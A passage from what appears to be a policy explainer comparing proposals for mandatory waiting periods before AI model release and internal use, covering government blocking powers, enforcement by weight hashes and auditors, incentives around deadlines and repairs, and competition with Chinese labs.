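| Patel's amendment | 90 days of public use before use in AI research | Public release during the wait |
| OpenAI's shared limits | None | Evidence of adequate safeguards at each limit |

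Amodei would also let the government block a model's public release, internal use or training if the model posed an unacceptable risk. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic's experience with the Fable 5 order helps explain this concern. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks disputes are unavoidable, because researchers cannot yet measure the risks well enough to settle them.

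AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

### Enforcement, deadlines and foreign rivals

Any waiting period needs a rule about which models it covers. If the wait applied only to a model much better than the one before it, a developer could avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small ones. annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered another wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

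A hash can prove which weights the developer filed and when, but not whether engineers are already using them. An auditor would need access to the company's internal records, or embedded evaluators would have to watch for unauthorized use. Amodei's proposal has a further difficulty, because engineers might use the same coding model to improve both a customer product and a training program on the same day.

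A fixed period could also discourage repairs. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait. Retraining changes the weights, so under a strict rule the developer would have to file a new hash and wait another 60 days. It might instead add a filter and leave the flaw in the model. annawang would let an auditor approve early use in an emergency, but only to respond to a specific incident. A shorter wait for small repairs would help, although someone would have to check that the repair was small.

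Deadlines create other reasons to hurry. A developer might rush to finish a model before a new law takes effect, or file an unfinished version early to start the waiting period sooner. But once the waiting period has started, finishing the tests before it ends doesn't allow an earlier release. A 10-day minimum would therefore remove the incentive to finish testing in three days, but companies that now test for three weeks might come to treat 10 days as enough.

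Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for a national rule. If a waiting period delayed American labs by two months but did not delay Chinese labs, it could halve the four-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. The effect might be smaller, because American labs have stronger models they have not released and Chinese developers may learn less if American models come out later.

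Amodei would keep export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety, and thinks the United States can slow down enough without stopping. Lifland argues that the American lead is far too short for the years of slower development he considers necessary, so he would prioritize an agreement with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. OpenAI has promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but has not proposed a minimum period.
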